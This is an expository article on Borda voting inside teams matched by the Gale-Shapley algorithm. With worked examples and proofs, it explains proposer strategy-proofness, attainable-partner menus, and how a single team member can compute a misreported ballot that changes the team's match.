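# Borda voting inside teams in Gale-Shapley matching: who can gain by misreporting, and what this predicts for AI agents that pool preferences

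## How does a team with divided opinions get one partner?

Stable matching is the problem of pairing participants on two sides of a market when both sides care whom they get, as with students and schools or young doctors and hospitals. In many such markets, a central office called a clearinghouse collects a ranking from each participant and computes the pairs, usually by deferred acceptance, also known as the Gale-Shapley algorithm. Gale and Shapley (2013), in *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage*, a 1962 paper reprinted in 2013, proved that the method always ends in a matching where no two participants would both do better by leaving their partners for each other. Roth (2007), in *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms*, traces the algorithm's history. Most American doctors find their first jobs through a clearinghouse that had developed a similar method in the early 1950s, and New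 York City's high schools and Boston's public schools later adopted versions of the algorithm.

Participants in a matching are often groups, though the theory usually treats each one as a single person with one ranking. Hospitals choosing residents, for example, weigh interviews, clinical evaluations and staffing needs, and the people in charge of each may disagree. *Matching with Committee Preferences* (Song, Nguyen and Lin, 2026) observes that the single ranking an institution reports "often conceals underlying disagreements". The group has to combine its members' rankings into one before the algorithm can start.

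Schmerler, Hazon and Kraus (2022), in *Strategic Voting in the Context of Stable-Matching of Teams*, were the first to analyse teams that pool their preferences by voting and then enter a stable-matching market. In their example, students form teams for a final-year project, mostly with friends or people who share their interests, and then look for a professor to advise them. The professors rank the teams. Each team gets one professor, and its members may well disagree about which one they want.

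The model has two stages. First, every team member ranks all the possible partners, and the Borda voting rule merges these rankings into a single team list. The team then submits that list to the clearinghouse as if it were one person's, and deferred acceptance matches the team using only that list. The team votes once and does not reconsider its list after a rejection.

For simplicity, Schmerler and colleagues assume that both sides of the market have the same number of participants, k, that everyone ranks everyone on the other side without ties, and that nobody stays single. Only one participant needs to be a team; the others can be individuals. The team can be on the proposing side, which makes offers, like a student team that approaches professors. It can also be on the receiving side, which holds or rejects offers, like a hiring committee that waits for applications.

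### From three rankings to one list

Under the Borda rule, each member ranks the k possible partners and gives k−1 points to their first choice, k−2 to the second, and so on down to 0 for the last. The team list orders the partners by total points.

The rule is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, an eighteenth-century French mathematician and naval engineer, who called it "election by order of merit". Barnett, in *The French Connection*, translates the example from Borda's 1784 paper, in which 21 voters rank three candidates. One candidate gets the most first places, eight, but the other thirteen voters all rank that candidate last. With 3, 2 and 1 points for the three places, this candidate comes last with 37 points. The candidate with the fewest first places, six, also has fourteen second places and wins with 47. The remaining candidate gets 42. (Starting at 1 point instead of 0 adds the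 same amount to every total, so it doesn't change the order.) Borda ranked all three candidates by their totals, so from the beginning the rule produced a full ranking as well as a winner.

Now take a small market. Team T has three members, p, q and r, and there are four possible partners, A, B, C and D. With k = 4, the points run from 3 to 0. Everyone votes truthfully:

| Member | Ranking | A | B | C | D |
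|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | C, B, A, D | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| q | A, C, B, D | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| r | A, B, C, D | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 7 | 5 | 6 | 0 |

The team list is therefore A, C, B, D. Since all three members have voted truthfully, it is T's sincere team list.

Borda also considered holding a separate vote on every pair of candidates, and proved that a candidate's points equal its total votes across all the pairs. In T's case, A gets two votes out of three against B, two against C and three against D, which makes 7. C gets one against A, two against B and three against D, which makes 6. B gets one against A, one against C and three against D, which makes 5. C ranks one point above B on the team list because p and q prefer C to B, while r prefers B.

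Totals can tie. If p left the team, q and r would together give A 6 points, B and C 3 each, and D none. Deferred acceptance needs a strict order, so the model uses a fixed rule that ranks tied partners alphabetically, which would put B before C. Roth points out that the algorithm works with any way of breaking ties, including a random one. With a fixed rule, though, anyone who knows the votes can work out the team's list exactly, which a lottery would prevent.

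### From the lists to a matching

A blocking pair is a team and a partner who are not matched with each other but who both prefer each other to their current partners. A matching is stable if it has no blocking pair. Gale and Shapley wanted stability for a practical reason. An applicant who prefers another college can approach it, and if that college prefers the applicant to someone it has already admitted, it will make the exchange, so the official assignment no longer holds.

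Gale and Shapley show that a stable matching need not exist when everyone being matched belongs to a single group. Suppose four students have to share two rooms. The first would most like to live with the second, the second with the third, and the third with the first, and all three put the fourth last. However they divide up, whoever shares with the fourth will want to move out, and one of the other two will prefer that person to their current roommate.

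With two sides, a stable matching always exists, and Gale and Shapley's proof is a procedure for finding one. In the first round, each team proposes to the partner at the top of its list. Each partner holds the best proposal received, without accepting it yet, and rejects the rest. In the next round, the rejected teams propose to the next partner on their lists, and each partner compares any new proposals with the one already held, again keeping the best and rejecting the others. The rounds continue until no team is rejected, and then the partners accept the proposals they hold. They wait until then because a partner who accepted in the first round might get a better offer in the third, and would then be half of a blocking pair.

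In a clearinghouse nobody actually proposes to anybody. A computer goes through these steps using the lists.

The procedure always ends, because no team proposes to the same partner twice. Gale and Shapley showed that with n teams and n partners it takes at most n² − 2n + 2 rounds. Every round except the last contains at least one rejection. The procedure ends once every partner has received an offer, so the last partner to receive one never rejects anyone, and each of the other n − 1 partners rejects at most n − 1 teams. That allows at most (n − 1)² rounds with rejections, plus the final round. Four teams therefore need at most ten rounds, and Gale and Shapley give a four-by-four example that takes all ten.

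The final matching is stable. Suppose a team prefers another partner to the one it got. It works down its list from the top, so it must have proposed to that partner earlier, and the partner must have turned it down for a team he or she liked better. Partners only leave a team for one they prefer, so that partner still has a team he or she likes better and has no wish to switch.

In the small market, three other participants compete with T. They are U, V and X, and their lists, like those of the four partners, are simply given:

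| Team | Team list | Partner | Partner's ranking of the teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | A, C, B, D | A | U, T, V, X |
| U | A, B, C, D | B | T, X, U, V |
| V | D, A, B, C | C | T, X, U, V |
| X | B, C, A, D | D | V, T, U, X |

In round 1, T and U both propose to A, V proposes to D, and X proposes to B. A ranks U above T, so A holds U's offer and rejects T. B and D each hold their only offer, and C has none.

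In round 2, T is the only team without an offer on hold, so it makes an offer to C, who is next on its list. C has no other offer and ranks T first, so C holds the offer. The procedure ends because every team now has an offer on hold.

T gets C, U gets A, V gets D and X gets B. This matching has no blocking pairs. U, V and X have their first choices. T would rather have A, but A prefers U.

Markets often have more than one stable matching, and the result then depends on which side makes the offers. Gale and Shapley give an example with three men, three women and three stable matchings. In one, all the men get their first choices and all the women their last. Another reverses this, and in the third everybody gets a second choice. In T's market, the four pairs stay the same if the partners propose instead. A asks U, D asks V, and B and C both ask T. T keeps C, who is higher on the team list,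 and rejects B, who then asks X. According to Gale and Shapley, the two directions agree only if there is just one stable matching, so with these lists T and C are paired whichever side proposes.

### Why second place counts

A won T's vote, but T did not get A. This possibility is the main difference between voting inside a matching market and voting in an ordinary election. Most research on the Borda rule, including most work on how voters can exploit it, uses the rule to choose a winner and ignores the rest of the order. In a matching market, the winner is only the first partner the team asks. If that partner refuses, the team asks its second choice, and then its third if the second also refuses. T's match with C depended on the order of C and B, neither of which won the vote.

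The lower part of the list, however, had no effect. T never reached B or D, so it would have been matched with C whichever of those two came last. How far down the list the algorithm goes depends on the other teams and the partners, so it can't be determined from the vote alone.

The matching also makes it clear when a voter gains by misreporting, which was a problem in earlier work on votes that produce a full ranking. In that setting, a voter gains if the misreport leads to a collective ranking they like better, but a ranking of candidates doesn't show which collective rankings a voter prefers. Researchers had to make an assumption about this. Bossert and Storcken, for instance, assumed that voters prefer the collective ranking that disagrees with their own on the fewest pairs of candidates. Schmerler and colleagues need no such assumption. Once the other participants' rankings are fixed,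 each team list leads to exactly one partner, and members have no reason to care about the list except for that partner. Since they have already ranked the partners, those rankings show whether a misreport helps them.

Song and colleagues think institutions should not have to merge their members' rankings into a single list, and they build a model of school admissions in which the rankings stay separate. A committee member supports an applicant who ranks at least as high as a benchmark person among those the school admits, and the school must admit applicants with at least as much support as those it would turn away. A matching that satisfies these conditions exactly may not exist, but their theorems provide approximate ones, with an error of about the size of the committee. For a committee of ten that fills a thousand places, the error is only around one per cent on each member's benchmark.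 T has three members and one place to fill, so an error of that size would make the approximation useless. Merging the rankings first avoids the problem, because the clearinghouse then receives one strict ranking from the team, as it would from any other participant, and Gale and Shapley's theorem applies unchanged.

The result is stable for the team's merged list but not for the members' own preferences. T is matched with C, which is p's first choice, q's second, and r's third, ahead of only D. Member r prefers B to C, and B, who is matched with X, ranks T above all other teams. If r were a participant in the market, r and B would be a blocking pair. But r only votes on T's list, and the clearinghouse uses only that list, which ranks C above B.

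Schmerler and colleagues open their paper with a student in the same position, whose team is about to get his third-choice professor when he would prefer his second choice. Deferred acceptance gives a proposing participant no reason to misreport, but the participant in this market is the team T, not its member r. C leads B by one point, and r casts one of the three ballots. Can r change the result by misreporting?

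## What does the guarantee for the proposing side promise, and to whom?

Deferred acceptance gives every proposer two guarantees. A proposer gets the best partner it could have in any stable matching, and it can never get a better one by submitting a false list. Economists call the procedure strategy-proof for proposers because of the second guarantee. When T proposes, both guarantees apply to T. How much they help p, q and r depends on how they work.

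### The best partner in any stable matching

Gale and Shapley called a stable matching optimal if every proposer is at least as well off in it as in any other stable matching. They proved that such a matching always exists, even though proposers compete for the same partners, and that deferred acceptance finds it.

A partner is possible for a team if at least one stable matching pairs them. The proof shows that a partner who is possible for a team never rejects it. In round 1, for example, A rejected T in favor of U, whose first choice is A. If a matching paired T with A, U would have a partner it liked less than A, and A would prefer U to T. U and A would then be a blocking pair, so no stable matching pairs T with A.

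In later rounds, the team that wins a partner may have preferred others, but all of them have already rejected it. If none of them was a possible partner for that team, the argument used for A applies again, and it can be repeated for each rejection until the procedure ends. A team moving down its list therefore loses only partners it could not have had in any stable matching.

The proposing side's best stable matching is the receiving side's worst. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) recounts that Donald Knuth showed in 1976 that this holds whichever side proposes, and that he credited the result to John Conway. Suppose a partner is matched with team A in the proposers' best stable matching and with team B in another stable matching. Team A's match in the first is the best it can get in any stable matching, so it prefers this partner to the one it has in the second. If the partner also preferred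 A to B, the two would be a blocking pair, and the second matching would not be stable. The partner must therefore prefer B.

"Best" here means best among stable matchings. An unstable matching may be better for some proposers, but Roth (1982), in *The Economics of Matching*, proved that no matching is better for all of them. In T's market, for example, C received the last proposal, and only T ever proposed to C. Any other team would be worse off with C, because it already has a partner it prefers. If T keeps C, T is no better off.

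### Why a false list cannot help a proposer

Optimality doesn't settle whether a team can gain by lying, because a false list changes which matchings count as stable. Under T's sincere team list, pairing T with B and X with C is unstable, since T and C prefer each other to their assigned partners. If T submits a list with B above C, the same matching becomes stable, and deferred acceptance produces it. B is worse than C by T's sincere list, but perhaps another false list could get T something better than C.

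Dubins and Freedman (1981), in *Machiavelli and the Gale-Shapley Algorithm*, and Roth, independently, proved that a proposer's true list gets it a partner at least as good as any other list would, whatever lists the other participants submit. This makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy, so a proposer doesn't need to know or guess what anyone else will report.

In Dubins and Freedman's proof, the liar, whom they call Machiavelli, waits in a hall until every other proposer has a partner. Waiting doesn't change the final matching, because the order in which proposers take their turns doesn't affect it. If T waits, U, V and X get their first choices, A, D and B, and C is left without a proposal. Once T comes in, the procedure ends as soon as someone proposes to C. T gets C by proposing to A and then C, but if T proposes to B first, B drops X, X proposes to C, and T keeps B.

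The main step of the proof is a lemma that compares two runs. In the second run, Machiavelli asks the same partners as in the first, plus some others. Every proposal and rejection in the first run then also happens in the second, whatever order he asks them in, provided he asks them all.

Now suppose that the truth gets him his third choice, while some lie would get him his second. There are two cases:

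- The lie has him ask only his first or second choice, or both. In the truthful run he asks both of them, so everything that happens under the lie must also happen there before he turns to his third choice. That includes the proposal that ends the procedure, so he could never have reached his third choice.
- The lie has him ask some worse partners as well. Strike them out. The shorter lie can't get him his second choice, as the first case showed, so it ends with that partner rejecting him. By the lemma, the same rejection happens under the longer lie.

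The same argument works for any pair of places on his list.

Roth also proved that no procedure that always produces a stable matching can make truth-telling a dominant strategy for everyone. Deferred acceptance makes it dominant for the proposing side, but participants on the receiving side can sometimes gain by lying.

Even on the proposing side, the guarantee covers only a proposer's own match. Dubins and Freedman give an example, credited to David Gale, with three students and three universities. The third student applies to her favourite university and displaces the second, who then displaces the first at another university. The first student then applies to the third student's favourite and displaces her. All three end up with their second choices. If the third student had applied to her second choice straight away, she would have got the same place, and the other two would have kept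 their first choices. A proposer can therefore help others by lying without worsening its own match, although Dubins and Freedman proved that a group of lying proposers can't all get better partners. Members of one team share a single match, so they can't help each other this way.

### Choosing from a menu

People in strategy-proof markets often misreport anyway. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2026), in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms*, suspect the usual description of the procedure is part of the reason, because the rounds of proposals and rejections don't make it plain that lying is useless. They instead describe the procedure through the participant's menu, which is the set of partners the participant could obtain by some report, with everyone else's reports held fixed.

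In a theorem published in 1979, Hammond showed that a procedure is strategy-proof exactly when truthful reporting always gets every participant its favourite item from its menu. The menu contains everything the participant could get by submitting some report, so a participant that gets the best item on it by telling the truth cannot gain by lying. If telling the truth ever got it a different item, it could gain by lying to get the best one.

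One way to find T's menu is to run the algorithm once for each partner. Roth showed that if any list gets a proposer a certain partner, a list with that partner at the top does too. T could therefore put A first, then B, then C, then D, and see each time whether it gets the partner it put first. Gonczarowski and colleagues found a method that needs only one run:

1. Take T out of the market and let the partners propose.
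2. Put on the menu every partner who prefers T to the match he or she has at the end of that run.

With T absent, A proposes to U and D proposes to V. B and C both rank T first and X second, so both propose to X, who prefers B and rejects C. C then proposes to U and V, but each prefers its current partner, so C stays unmatched.

| Partner | Match without T | Partner's ranking of the teams | Prefers T? |
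|---|---|---|---|
| A | U | U, T, V, X | No |
| B | X | T, X, U, V | Yes |
| C | none | T, X, U, V | Yes |
| D | V | V, T, U, X | No |

T's menu is {B, C}. A is at the top of T's list but was never available. The list ranks C above B, so T gets C, as it did when the teams proposed.

Gonczarowski and colleagues use a small example to explain why the partners propose when we work out the result of a procedure in which teams propose. A market has two partners and two teams, and a third team then joins. Each of the first two teams most wants the partner who likes the other team best. If the teams propose before the newcomer joins, both get their first choices, and both partners would rather have the newcomer. But if the newcomer then proposes to either partner, the team it displaces proposes to the other partner, who accepts it and drops the team already there. The dropped team then proposes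 to the newcomer's partner, who prefers it to the newcomer. The newcomer ends up with nobody, so its menu is empty. If the partners propose instead, each gets its favourite team at the start and neither wants the newcomer, which correctly gives an empty menu.

We can see why the method works in general by supposing that T stays in the market while the partners propose, but refuses everyone. The others end up exactly as they would without T. Partners work down their rankings, so the ones who propose to T are those who rank T above their final match. T's list doesn't affect which partners these are. It remains to show that when teams propose, T gets its favourite of these partners.

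Gonczarowski and colleagues prove this with shortened lists, which name only some of the partners and leave T single if no listed partner accepts it. They rely on the known fact that the same participants stay single in every stable matching, which Cho (2016) also proves in *Two-Sided Matching Theory*.

Suppose T lists only C, the partner it actually gets. The matching that pairs them is still stable, so T must have a partner in every stable matching, including the one that results when partners propose. T accepts only C, so C must propose to T. Until then T refuses everyone, just as it does in the imagined run, so C also proposes to T in the imagined run and is therefore on the menu.

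Now suppose T lists only the partners it prefers to C, which here means only A. When teams propose, A rejects T as before, and T stays single. T must then also stay single when partners propose. This means A never proposes to T in that run, because T would have held the offer and ended up with a partner. So no partner T prefers to C is on the menu.

A team's menu can be larger than the set of partners it could have in a stable matching. T's market has only one stable matching under the current lists, so C is T's only possible partner in Gale and Shapley's sense. B is also on the menu because the menu covers every list T might submit, while the stable matchings depend on the list it does submit.

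The length of a team's menu depends heavily on competition. Gonczarowski and colleagues consider random lists in a market with one more applicant than there are places. With 1,001 teams and 1,000 partners, their formula gives an average menu of at most about 7.5 partners, and a team gets, on average, its 118th choice or worse. With 1,000 teams, a team gets about its seventh choice on average, which is only possible if the average menu has more than a hundred partners. In the model of Schmerler and colleagues, where the numbers are equal, teams may therefore have plenty to disagree about. These figures are only a rough guide, because real participants tend to want the same partners and random lists don't reflect that.

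### What the members of a team get

The theorems are about lists, and the proofs don't depend on whose preferences a list expresses. If T submits A, C, B, D, no other list could have got it a partner who comes earlier in that order. This fully protects a person who has that ranking, as q does. But r ranks B above C, and when T's menu consists of those two partners, the guarantee ensures that T gets C even though r prefers B.

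The theorem is about a participant that knows what it wants and decides what list to submit. No member of T decides T's list, either, because each member controls only one of the three ballots. If r could write T's list alone, r would have no reason to lie, because r's true ranking would get T the partner r likes best on the menu, B. Lying can help r only because the other two ballots also count.

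The guarantee still limits what a manipulator, a member who misreports to change the team's match, can do. We can treat the sincere team list as T's true preference and the list the misreport produces as the lie. By strategy-proofness, T can't get a partner higher on the sincere list by submitting the lie, so any misreport that changes the match gives the team a partner lower on that list. For T, that can only be B, and a manipulator can get B only by moving B above C on the team list. Moving A or D makes no difference. Schmerler and colleagues similarly conclude from Roth's theorem that a team's match stays the same as long as everyone who was below its partner on the list stays below.

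It also follows that a manipulator who gains always makes at least one teammate worse off. If every member truly preferred the new partner to the old one, each would give the new partner more points when voting truthfully, and the new partner would rank above the old one on the sincere team list. But the new partner ranks lower on that list, so at least one member must prefer the old one, and that member can't be the manipulator who gained. In T's case, both p and q prefer C to B. The argument doesn't depend on how many members misreport, so even if all of them lied together, they could not all gain.

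But the losers may be a minority. Suppose two members of T rank the partners B, C, A, D and the third ranks them C, A, D, B. C gets 7 points and B gets 6, so with the same menu T is matched with C, although two of its three members prefer B. If a lie got the team B instead, those two would each gain one place and the third would lose three. The total losses from such a trade are always at least as large as the total gains, counted in places on the members' true rankings, because the old partner's sincere Borda total is at least as high as the new one's. The Borda rule treats places as a measure of how much people care, which they may not be.

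Members have no reason to lie if they all have the same favourite on the menu. Every member gives that partner more points than anyone else on the menu, so the team gets that partner even if the members disagree about the rest. In T, all three members rank D last, and q and r both rank A first, but neither A nor D is on the menu. The menu contains only B and C. Since p and q prefer C and r prefers B, only r has anything to gain from a false ballot.

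## Can one member of a proposing team change the match by misreporting?

Yes. Suppose that p and q vote truthfully, and that r reports B, A, D, C instead of the true A, B, C, D. The totals are then:

| Member | Reported ranking | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | C, B, A, D | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| q | A, C, B, D | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| r | B, A, D, C | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 6 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

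A and B tie, and the alphabetical rule puts A first. T's list changes from A, C, B, D under sincere reports to A, B, C, D.

Nobody else's list has changed, so round 1 goes as before, and A rejects T. In round 2, T proposes to B instead of C. B ranks T first and drops X. In round 3, X proposes to C, who holds the offer because it has no other. Every team now has an offer on hold, so T gets B, U gets A, V gets D and X gets C.

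The lie gets r a second choice instead of a third, but it moves p from first choice to second and q from second to third. Outside the team, X loses its first choice, and C, who ranks T above everyone, ends up with X.

A majority vote between B and C, the only partners on T's menu, would have kept C by two votes to one.

A smaller lie would also have worked. Together p and q give C two more points than B, and B wins ties against C, so r has to rank B at least two places above C. The true ranking puts B only one place above. Six of the 24 possible ballots meet this condition, including A, B, D, C, which swaps r's last two choices, and B, A, C, D, which swaps the first two. The ballot in the table ranks B first and C last, so it would work even if ties went to C. Adding a second honest member with r's ranking would have had the same effect as the lie. Manipulation leverage, which measures how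 many extra truthful votes a lie is worth, is based on this kind of comparison.

### A Borda election with candidates who cannot win

T gets the partner on its menu that ranks highest on its list, and r's ballot can change the list but not the menu. Once r knows the menu, the rounds of proposals and rejections no longer matter, and r only needs one attainable partner, the target, to finish ahead of the others in the team's Borda vote.

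Unlike in an ordinary Borda election, the ballot still lists all k partners, including those T can't get. The unattainable partners can't win, but r can widen the point gap between B and C by ranking them in between. If the ballot listed only B and C, r could give B at most one point more than C, and C would win by two votes to one. With A and D on the ballot as well, r can give B three points more. Although all three members like D least, r can safely rank D above C, because T can't get A or D however many points they receive.

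One member can outvote the rest of the team this way. If all but one of a team's n members rank C exactly one place above B, C leads by n − 1 points. The last member can give B up to k − 1 points more than C, which is enough to put B ahead whenever there are more partners than team members. In a team of five choosing among twenty professors, C would lead by four points, and the dissenter could make up nineteen. In practice the teammates' lead will often be larger, since some of the other professors are likely to come between C and B on an honest ballot. But the dissenter can always report the largest possible gap, while honest teammates are limited to the gaps in their true rankings.

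Defenders of the Borda rule see this sensitivity to gaps as a merit. The economist Kenneth Arrow required that a group's ordering of two candidates depend only on how each voter orders those two. Maskin (2025), in *Borda’s Rule and Arrow’s Independence Condition*, argues that this is too strict, because it prevents a voting rule from taking account of how strongly people feel. He proposes a weaker condition and proves that, together with several other axioms, it singles out the Borda rule. As Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, explains, the weaker condition also lets the number of candidates ranked between the two count, since it gives some information about the strength of a voter's preference. (Gendler also constructs rules for three candidates that meet the condition and are far from Borda's, so the condition alone does not single out the Borda rule.)

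B and C are next to each other on r's honest ballot. By moving A and D between them, r makes the weakest possible preference look like the strongest possible one, and no one can tell from the ballot. In an ordinary election, a candidate used as padding might win, but a team member can avoid that risk by padding with partners the team cannot get.

### How to compute the lie

Schmerler and colleagues give an algorithm for a single manipulator in a proposing team. The manipulator names a target, and the algorithm either produces a ballot that gets the team matched with that target or establishes that no ballot can. It doesn't mention menus and relies on repeated runs of deferred acceptance. For r, it goes like this:

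1. Work out the list that the other members' votes produce without r's. Start an empty set of rivals.
2. Run deferred acceptance with this list as T's list, and see whom T gets.
3. If T gets someone who is above the target on the list, add that partner to the rivals, move him or her to the place directly below the target, and run deferred acceptance again. Repeat this until T gets the target or someone below the target.
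4. If T gets someone below the target, give up. No ballot will work.
5. Otherwise, start r's ballot by putting the target first.
6. Put everyone who is not a rival in the next places, in any order.
7. Put the rivals in the last places, in the reverse of their order on the list from step 1, so that the strongest rival comes at the very bottom.
8. Add this ballot to the other members' votes and run deferred acceptance once more. If T gets the target, r has a successful ballot. If not, none exists.

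r tries A first, because A is the best partner r could hope for. The votes of p and q give C 5 points, A 4, B 3 and D 0, so the starting list is C, A, B, D. With this list T gets C, who is above A. C becomes a rival and moves below A, which makes the list A, C, B, D. In the next run A rejects T, and T gets C again. C is already below A, so r gives up on A.

Next, r tries B and goes back to the starting list. With that list T gets C, so C becomes a rival and moves directly below B. The list is now A, B, C, D, and T gets B. So r puts B first, then A and D in either order, and C last. One of these two rankings is B, A, D, C, the lie at the start of this section.

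Each run produces the attainable partner ranked highest on the current list, so Step 3 finds, one at a time, the attainable partners whom the other members' votes place above the target. A was also above B on the starting list, but A is unattainable, so no run produced A and r did not need to push A down.

The target goes first on r's ballot because that gives it k − 1 points, the most one ballot can give. Attainable partners who are already below the target on the other members' list then stay below it wherever r puts them, because they get fewer points from r than the target does.

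The order of the rivals matters when there are several. Take another team, with four members and four possible partners, E, F, G and H, of whom all but G are attainable. Three members vote honestly:

| Ballot | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E, F, H, G | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| E, H, F, G | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| F, H, E, G | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 6 | 0 | 5 |

The fourth member's true ranking is H, E, F, G. If this member votes truthfully, E gets 9 points, H 8 and F 7, so the team gets E. Moving G up to second place gives the ballot H, G, E, F. E and H then tie at 8 points, and E still wins because ties are broken alphabetically. The algorithm's ballot is H, G, F, E, which leaves H with 8 points and E and F with 7 each, so the team gets H. This ballot puts E, the strongest rival, last because a single point would tie it with H, whereas F can get one point and still finish behind H.

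This lie also works only if the ballot includes G, whom everyone ranks last and nobody can get. If all four members ranked only E, F and H, the three honest ballots would give E 4 points, F 3 and H 2. The fourth member could at best produce a three-way tie at 4, which E would win.

The algorithm is fast because each repetition of step 3 moves one partner from above the target to below it. With twenty partners, it needs at most twenty-one runs of deferred acceptance, including the final check. Trying every ballot is impractical even in a fairly small market, since twenty partners can be ranked in about 2.4 quintillion ways. One run takes on the order of k² steps, so the total grows roughly as k³, and trying every possible target multiplies this by at most k. The single-run method that Gonczarowski and colleagues found for computing a menu would make the algorithm faster still, because the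 manipulator can identify the rivals from the menu and the other members' totals.

### Why the algorithm never misses a lie

Any ballot that comes out of step 8 works, because r has just checked it. The proof therefore has to show that when the algorithm fails, no successful ballot exists.

Suppose the algorithm returns failure at step 4, so the rearranged list gets T someone below the target. If some other list could get T the target, a team whose true preferences were the rearranged list would gain by submitting that other list. This can't happen, because deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for the proposing side. So no list, and therefore no ballot of r's, can get T the target.

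If the algorithm gets past step 4, the target is attainable, and r has to get it above every rival. Each rival is also attainable, because T got that partner in one of the runs. T always gets the highest partner on its menu, so it can't end up with the target if its final list has a rival above the target. Schmerler and colleagues prove this without menus, by combining a 2006 result by Chien-Chung Huang with the consequence of Roth's theorem that a match can change only if someone below it moves above it. Huang's result is that a proposer keeps the same match if it reorders the partners above that match among themselves and those below it among themselves. Both facts also follow from the menu, since everyone above a proposer's match is unattainable.

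We still need to show that if any ballot keeps all the rivals below the target, the algorithm's ballot does too. We compare the algorithm's ballot with some successful ballot, which we call the model ballot. The target comes first on the algorithm's ballot, so it gets at least as many points there as on the model ballot. Any rival who gets no more points from the algorithm's ballot than from the model ballot therefore still finishes below the target.

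Suppose a rival gets s points from the algorithm's ballot and fewer from the model ballot. Exactly s partners rank below this rival on the algorithm's ballot, and they are all rivals, because rivals fill the bottom of that ballot. Including the first rival, that makes s + 1 rivals. The model ballot has only s places worth less than s points, so it must give at least one of these rivals s points or more. This can't be the first rival, so it must be one the algorithm ranked lower. The algorithm ranks rivals lower when the other members' votes favor them more, so this second rival is stronger than the first. The second rival still lost to the target with at least s points from the model ballot, so the first rival must also lose with exactly s points from the algorithm's ballot.

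The counting step uses the pigeonhole principle, which says that s + 1 items can't fit into s places without two sharing a place. This is the only part of the proof that concerns the vote. Everything about the matching follows from strategy-proofness, which means that T as a whole can't gain by misreporting its list. As a result, r only has to find out who is attainable and solve a voting problem, without tracing the chain of proposals and rejections that each possible team list would set off. Computer scientists have known since the late 1980s how to solve that kind of voting problem quickly for a single voter.

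### Negotiating teams

Putting the target first can be a mistake in a closely related model. *Strategic Voting in the Context of Negotiating Teams* (Schmerler and Hazon, 2021) studies a team that votes on a ranking of possible outcomes and then negotiates with one other party. The two parties take turns offering an outcome. The party that receives an offer either accepts it, which ends the negotiation, or vetoes it and makes the next offer from the remaining outcomes. If only one outcome remains, the parties must accept it.

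Schmerler and Hazon assume that the parties know each other's rankings and think ahead perfectly. Under these assumptions, one can nearly predict the result by comparing the parties' first choices, then their top two, then their top three, and so on until they share an outcome. If they share only one at that point, it is the result. If they share two, the result depends on the total number of outcomes and on who makes the first offer. A manipulator may not know who will start, so Schmerler and Hazon require a lie that achieves the target outcome in either case.

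In their example, the outcomes are a, b, c and the manipulator's target, here called z. The other party ranks them b, z, a, c. Four honest members vote as follows:

| Ballot | a | b | c | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z, c, a, b | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| z, b, a, c | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| b, z, a, c | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| b, a, c, z | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 8 | 3 | 8 |

The other party's first choice is b, so z can win only in the comparison of the top two. The manipulator needs z among the team's top two and b outside them.

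If the manipulator puts z first, z has 11 points. Even if the manipulator puts b last, b has 8 points, more than a (at most 7) or c (at most 5). So b comes second on the team's list, and both parties have b and z as their top two. Working backwards from the last possible offer then gives z if the other party starts and b if the team starts.

The ballot a, z, c, b works. It gives z a total of 10, a and b 8 each, and c 4. Ties are broken alphabetically, so the team's list is z, a, b, c. Now z is the only outcome in both parties' top two, and it is the result whichever party starts. The manipulator had to rank a first, though nobody was aiming for that outcome, because only a could push b out of second place. Schmerler and Hazon call this a "destructive action" against b.

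In the matching model, a third partner can never help like this. If the third partner is unattainable, T passes over that partner and the result is the same. If the third partner is attainable, the target has one more competitor to beat. In a negotiation, however, the result depends on whether b is in the top two, and that depends on the other outcomes as well as on z.

This happens because the negotiation is not strategy-proof for the team. A team that makes the first offer and truly ranks the outcomes z, b, a, c gets b if it reports that ranking, but gets z, its first choice, if it reports z, a, b, c. The result is therefore not always the team's favorite from a menu that doesn't depend on its report.

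A lie in the negotiation model is still easy to compute. Schmerler and Hazon's method checks each point where the comparison could stop, from the first choices down to the top half of the list. For each one, it fills the top of the ballot with the target and the strongest outcomes that the other party does not rank that high, and puts the rest below them. This works for Borda and every other rule that gives points by position. But the manipulator has to plan for each stopping point separately, whereas r needed only the menu.

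### What a manipulator has to know

The matching algorithm takes a great deal of information as given. Schmerler and colleagues imagine a student who gets unauthorized access to the professors' rankings and the other teams' lists. The student must also know how his teammates will vote, which may be easier to learn because teammates usually talk about what they want.

A manipulator can work out whether a misreport would help without knowing everyone's preferences. It is enough to know the team's menu, which is the set of partners it could attain, and the teammates' point totals for the partners on it. The menu replaces information about the other teams and the partners, and the totals replace the teammates' ballots. A clearinghouse that explained deferred acceptance through menus, as Gonczarowski and colleagues propose, wouldn't reveal this information, because it would give the explanation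 before anyone had submitted a list. But a student who knows which professors have accepted similar teams in the past may be able to guess most of the menu.

In T's case r could manage with even less, because either half of the information is enough.

Suppose r knows how p and q will vote but knows nothing about the rest of the market. Any successful lie by r that keeps A on top changes the team list to A, B, C, D, which is r's true ranking. T then gets r's favorite among the attainable partners. The lie therefore can't hurt r, whichever partners are attainable, and it helps when T can get B and C but not A. So keeping the other teams' lists secret wouldn't protect T against r.

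Suppose instead that r knows the menu is {B, C} but doesn't know how p and q will vote. Putting B first and C last gives B the largest possible advantage over C. This ballot gets T matched with B whenever any other ballot would, so again the lie can't hurt r. If p and q also know the menu, they should put C first and B last for the same reason. If all three do this, C gets six points from p and q, B gets three from r, and T is matched with C again. When there are two attainable partners and everyone exaggerates, the Borda vote becomes a majority vote. The lie at the start of this section worked because r exaggerated while the others were honest.

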